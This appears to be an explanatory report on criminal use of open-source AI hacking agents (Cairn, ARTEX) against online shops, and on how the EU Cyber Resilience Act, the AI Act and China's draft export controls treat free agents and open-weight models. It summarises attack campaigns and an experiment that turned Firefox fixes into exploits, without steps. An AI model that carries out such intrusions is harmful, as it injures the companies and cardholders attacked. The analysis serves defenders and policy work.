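Officials are worried even if the methods are old. A bank can withstand one familiar attack and still struggle with hundreds at once. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. In October, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called AI a "systemic risk" to the global financial system, according to PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026).

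### How far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months, about twice Raschka's later estimate for general ability. In an earlier study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months. It measured the time between the releases of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and those of closed models that performed similarly on its tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

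The two estimates overlap and come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between the studies.

Even a few months' lead over open-weight models can help defenders, so Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight progress has made it pointless to debate who should have Anthropic's strongest model. But that lead doesn't protect companies with old, unrepaired flaws. Gambit's thief and NorForge's operator broke into well over a hundred companies mainly with DeepSeek's cheap Flash model, which was not the strongest open-weight model available.

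Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, a better open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That is far more than the $50 for a break-in at an online shop, but one such attack could work against many Firefox users. Other open-source projects that publish their fixes early could face the same problem.

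### The same agents in legitimate testing

Strix is meant for authorised security testing, the kind red teams do, and Cairn is good at it. If a scan costs about $25, a small online shop could afford one every month, even if it could never hire a red team. Fagerland recommends that companies use such agents to test everything they have on the internet, according to Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*.

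The low success rate is less of a problem for attackers than for defenders, because an attacker who fails at eleven shops can still profit from the twelfth. A shop owner with one site to protect can't tell from a test that finds nothing whether the site is secure or the agent missed something.

Fixing flaws also takes more work than testing for them. Bank of America assigned 1,000 contractors and 3,000 employees to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other leading models had found, PYMNTS reports. A small shop may depend on one outside developer who visits every few months, while an attack using an AI agent takes about a day.

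There appears to be no published count of authorised tests with Cairn or Strix, so nobody can say whether these tools have prevented more break-ins than they have caused. The documented harm includes more than a million card numbers stolen in two of the campaigns. The benefits are plausible but mostly unreported, because a company that repairs a flaw in time has no reason to announce it.

Removing Cairn from the internet would probably achieve little. The attackers Unit 42 described were already using their own modified copy, and a basic harness is easy to write. Criminals also have other frameworks. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that between October 3 and November 5 the company's decoy servers received requests from attackers' agents running on ARTEX, another open-source testing framework. The requests included working notes from the agents' campaigns, which let Amazon see operations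 it might otherwise have missed.

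## How EU law and China's export rules treat free agents

The publisher of a free coding agent may still owe legal duties to the people who install it. In the EU, this depends mostly on whether the publisher makes money from the agent. China has proposed export controls on advanced AI technology, including agents, with concessions for open-source releases.

### When a free program counts as commercial

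The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. It covers open-source software only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". A company can still be a manufacturer under the act if it gives its product away. Signs of commercial activity include charging for the program, selling support for more than it costs to provide, and using the program as a platform for selling other services. Requiring users' personal data can also count, unless the publisher needs it only for security, compatibility or interoperability.

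Donations are harder to classify. Under the act's recitals, which explain the law but don't impose duties, accepting donations above the cost of developing and providing the software is a sign of commercial activity, but accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not. A developer who receives €500 a month in donations and spends €200 on the software could arguably be classified either way.

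People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the act, and a site like GitHub or npm doesn't become a distributor just by hosting a program. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 assigns responsibility to whoever publishes and controls a project. A volunteer with permission to add code to Codex CLI would therefore not be responsible for the program.

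The Commission's final guidance, published on July 27, 2026, treats paid enterprise editions and services monetised through the software as commercial, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* (2026). The risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can rule definitively. No authority appears to have classified any of the agents discussed below, so what follows about them is an interpretation of the text.

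### What a manufacturer owes

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026, and most of their other duties start on December 11, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A flaw is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A first warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

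The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must inform affected users. Similar rules apply to severe incidents, such as an attacker adding malicious code to a product. If Cline counts as a manufacturer and somebody tampered with one of its releases today, it would have 24 hours from learning of the attack to send the first warning. In February, Cline withdrew the tampered version after about eight hours, so a warning sent on time could still have arrived after the downloads had stopped.

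From December 2027, manufacturers must also assess a product's risks, record its components, release it without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Coding agents aren't on the act's list of products that need stricter checks, so their makers can generally assess compliance themselves. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

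Once a fix is available, manufacturers will have to publish information about the flaw, though they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would be too risky. That rule would bar a company from leaving a fix for a serious flaw unannounced indefinitely, as OpenCode did in September. The reporting duty already in force would have applied to OpenCode's flaw only if someone had exploited it.

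This system is hard to apply to agents that change every week. If a new feature increases the security risk or gives the product a purpose the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, it can count as a "substantial modification" and may require a fresh assessment. Letting an agent control a web browser might qualify, but an ordinary security fix would not. Companies may publish unfinished versions that don't comply, but only with a visible notice and for a limited testing period, so a permanent "beta" label would not exempt an agent.

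### Lighter duties for stewards

The act calls an organisation an open-source software steward if it doesn't sell the software but provides sustained support for particular open-source programs intended for commercial use and ensures they remain viable. A steward has to be a legal person, such as a foundation or company, so an individual volunteer can't be one. The Linux Foundation fund that holds MCP looks like a steward, and the foundation planned for OpenClaw would probably be one too.

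Under Article 24, *Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a steward must have a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws. It must also cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited flaws. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the Commission did not exempt organisations that provide only incidental support. A company that lends OpenClaw an engineer for a few hours a month therefore has no clear exemption, but it probably doesn't count as a steward, since the recitals describe stewards as playing "a main role" in keeping a project viable.

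### A volunteer's agent, OpenCode and a commercial fork

A student who publishes an agent under the MIT licence, takes no money and collects no personal data is outside the act, even if a million people install it. If she later sells access to models through it, she will probably become a manufacturer under the act.

OpenCode is already in that position, because the company behind it sells access to models through the free program. This closely matches the recitals' example of a platform for selling other services. The same reasoning probably makes OpenAI the manufacturer of Codex CLI, despite the Apache licence.

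A manufacturer may also be responsible for the servers behind its program. The act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the software for it or had it developed. OpenAI's model service could therefore be part of Codex CLI. Anthropic's servers would not be part of OpenCode, because the act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

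A company that builds a fork of OpenCode into a paid product is the manufacturer of the whole product, including the code it inherited. It must check outside components carefully, for example by looking at their update history or searching public databases of flaws. A database search would have missed OpenCode's September flaw, which had no CVE number. If the company finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainers and, where applicable, give them its fix, which the MIT licence alone would not require.

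A bank that adapts OpenCode only for its own programmers doesn't supply the program to anyone else, so it should not count as a manufacturer.

| Duty under the Cyber Resilience Act | Volunteer's agent | Free agent whose company sells hosted models | Paid product built on a fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws, since September 2026 | No | Probably | Yes |
| Secure design and updates, from December 2027 | No | Probably | Yes, including for inherited code |
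| Check outside components, from December 2027 | No | Probably | Yes |
| Possible fines | No | Probably | Yes |

### The AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A harness contains no model but supplies such components, so an agent that combines a harness with a working model is probably an AI system.

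The EU's AI Act generally exempts open-source AI systems. The exemption doesn't apply to systems supplied for a high-risk use, such as selecting job applicants, or for a prohibited practice, such as certain kinds of manipulation. It also doesn't cover transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI when this isn't obvious. An agent that answers strangers' bug reports, as Cline's did, could fall under those duties even if all its code is open.

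A company that makes money from an open-source system may also lose the exemption, since the recitals exclude components monetised through paid support or other services. Losing it would make little difference to OpenCode, because the act has few requirements for a system that only helps people write software.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI apply to whoever provides the model, because a model's abilities carry over into every product built on it. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The first two duties don't apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if its weights and information about its architecture and use are public. OpenCode's developers have none of these duties for a model that Anthropic or Z.ai trained.

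Openness doesn't exempt a model with "systemic risk" from the act's duties. Its provider must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the provider can contest this. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese models trained with the most computation used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. Even if these models have open weights, their providers would have the full set of duties.

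A model's licence can also disqualify it from the exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a licence does not qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires separate commercial licences for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot, so it probably fails this test, though no authority appears to have ruled on the question.

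Someone who retrains a model can become a provider too. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. Cursor would have become a provider of Composer 2 if its further training used more than a third of the computation Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

### Who answers for a combined agent

Suppose a German design firm connects OpenCode to GLM-5.3-Flash on a rented server. Z.ai must meet the duties attached to the model, and OpenCode's company is probably responsible for the security of the harness. The firm is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. It could also count as the system's provider, because it combined the parts and put the result into service for its own use. There appears to be no official decision on an agent assembled this way.

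The open-source label hardly matters for ordinary programming. But a firm that used a coding agent to rank job applicants would turn a general tool into a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. It could not pass those duties to a volunteer who wrote the harness, because the act exempts suppliers of most open-source tools from having to sign cooperation agreements with providers of high-risk systems.

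If the agent deletes a customer's database, who pays depends mostly on contracts and national law, as neither act determines this. The customer would probably claim against the firm first, because the firm chose what the agent could access. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both disclaim the authors' liability.

A separate directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if they weren't at fault. According to the recitals of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, missing security updates can trigger this liability. The directive applies to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026, but it will rarely help professional developers, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who write such software aren't liable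 for its defects, though a company that builds it into a commercial product can be.

### Whether maintainers should carry these duties

When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, open-source organisations warned of a "chilling effect" on free software. Volunteers have no income from their code to pay for risk assessments, and they cannot control who uses it. If publishing an agent could lead to a fine, some developers would keep their agents private or stop improving them. Companies would lose components they rely on, and outsiders would have less code to inspect.

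The reply is that companies profiting from the software should carry the duties. They know how they use it, can spread the cost across their customers and can choose another component if a project looks neglected. EU legislators largely accepted this argument. The final act exempts volunteers, gives stewards light duties and makes the company that sells a product responsible for everything in it.

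This works well for a small library inside a commercial product, because a manufacturer stands between the volunteer and the user. It works less well for a coding agent, which developers often install directly. If the student's free agent has a serious flaw, there may be no company with a duty to find it, and its users' employers have to protect themselves. The act lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, which users or companies could pay for. These programmes could help with popular volunteer projects, but they can't make anyone maintain them.

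The rules also burden small companies that give away a program and sell a service. A company as small as OpenCode's was at launch would still have a manufacturer's duties, although authorities can't fine micro or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline. These duties seem reasonable for a company that sells a service through a program that can read its users' files and passwords, but they could discourage a developer from taking a first paying customer.

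### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six AI technologies proposed for a ban and 17 for licensing.

No final list appears to have followed by early December, but one part was binding immediately. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or let a foreign owner take control of it. This includes exports already under way.

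The draft assesses agents on how well they plan, divide up tasks, work with other agents, use tools and operate a computer. It includes measures such as accuracy and success rate, so a program isn't covered just because it is an agent. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, exporting the most advanced agents would require a licence, and exporting agents for highly sensitive areas, such as the military and core government work, would be banned. The draft would also ban exports of AI that is highly capable of producing malicious code, escaping from sandboxes or copying itself. AI that finds software flaws, which defenders also need, would require a licence.

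Under the draft, a large model's weights and core technology would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the compute threshold as of October 20, but Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The top-ten condition is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking. A small, cheap model could qualify through popularity alone. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash might, since Colville notes that it ranked first for usage on OpenRouter.

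China's commerce ministry says in its published answers that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A new open-source release of a listed technology would still be an export, but under an "automatic licence".

| How a Chinese company supplies a listed model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
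| As a lightweight version on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| It publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| It runs the model on its own overseas cloud | Automatic licence |
| It delivers private weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

A developer in Europe could therefore go on using Kimi in OpenCode through Moonshot's API, or with weights downloaded earlier.

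It is unclear how automatic the licence would be. The ministry said companies could export almost as soon as they reported, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. But Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences, and that those for goods usually take ten working days. That wait would be tolerable for a model released twice a year, but it would badly disrupt an agent like Qwen Code if each new version needed a licence. The draft doesn't make clear whether a harness without a model would meet the conditions.

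Early signs suggest Beijing wants to monitor open releases rather than stop them. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that, according to a state broadcaster's social media account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. After the draft came out, Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the two-trillion threshold.

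The ministry calls the revision routine, but Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors calls it "more than routine maintenance" in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), because it covers industries where China has a growing advantage. Colville argues that even if the licences prove convenient, the ministries would gain a way to delay or block releases. Foreign users of Chinese open-weight models could then lose access to later versions.

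### What these laws cannot reach

The Cyber Resilience Act imposes no duties on a criminal who changes an open-source agent and runs it privately, because they don't supply it to anyone. The original developer may also fall outside the act if they don't make money from the program. Even a commercial framework could comply and still be useful to attackers, because the act mainly requires a product to be secure, not harmless to third parties. Fixing every flaw in Cairn, for example, would make it more reliable for thieves as well as for legitimate testers.

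Attacking an online shop is an ordinary crime, not one of the AI Act's prohibited practices. The police have to identify the attacker and investigate. The duties on model providers might make some attacks harder, but they give a provider no control over downloaded weights.

China's draft rules would control exports of technology, and an attacker in China who uses an agent against a foreign company doesn't obviously export anything. The rules also wouldn't stop foreign attackers from using a Chinese model through an API or running one whose weights are already public. A future ban on exporting AI for malicious code could keep some specialised tools from leaving China, but the campaigns with Cairn and Hermes Agent relied on general models and harnesses that anyone could already download.
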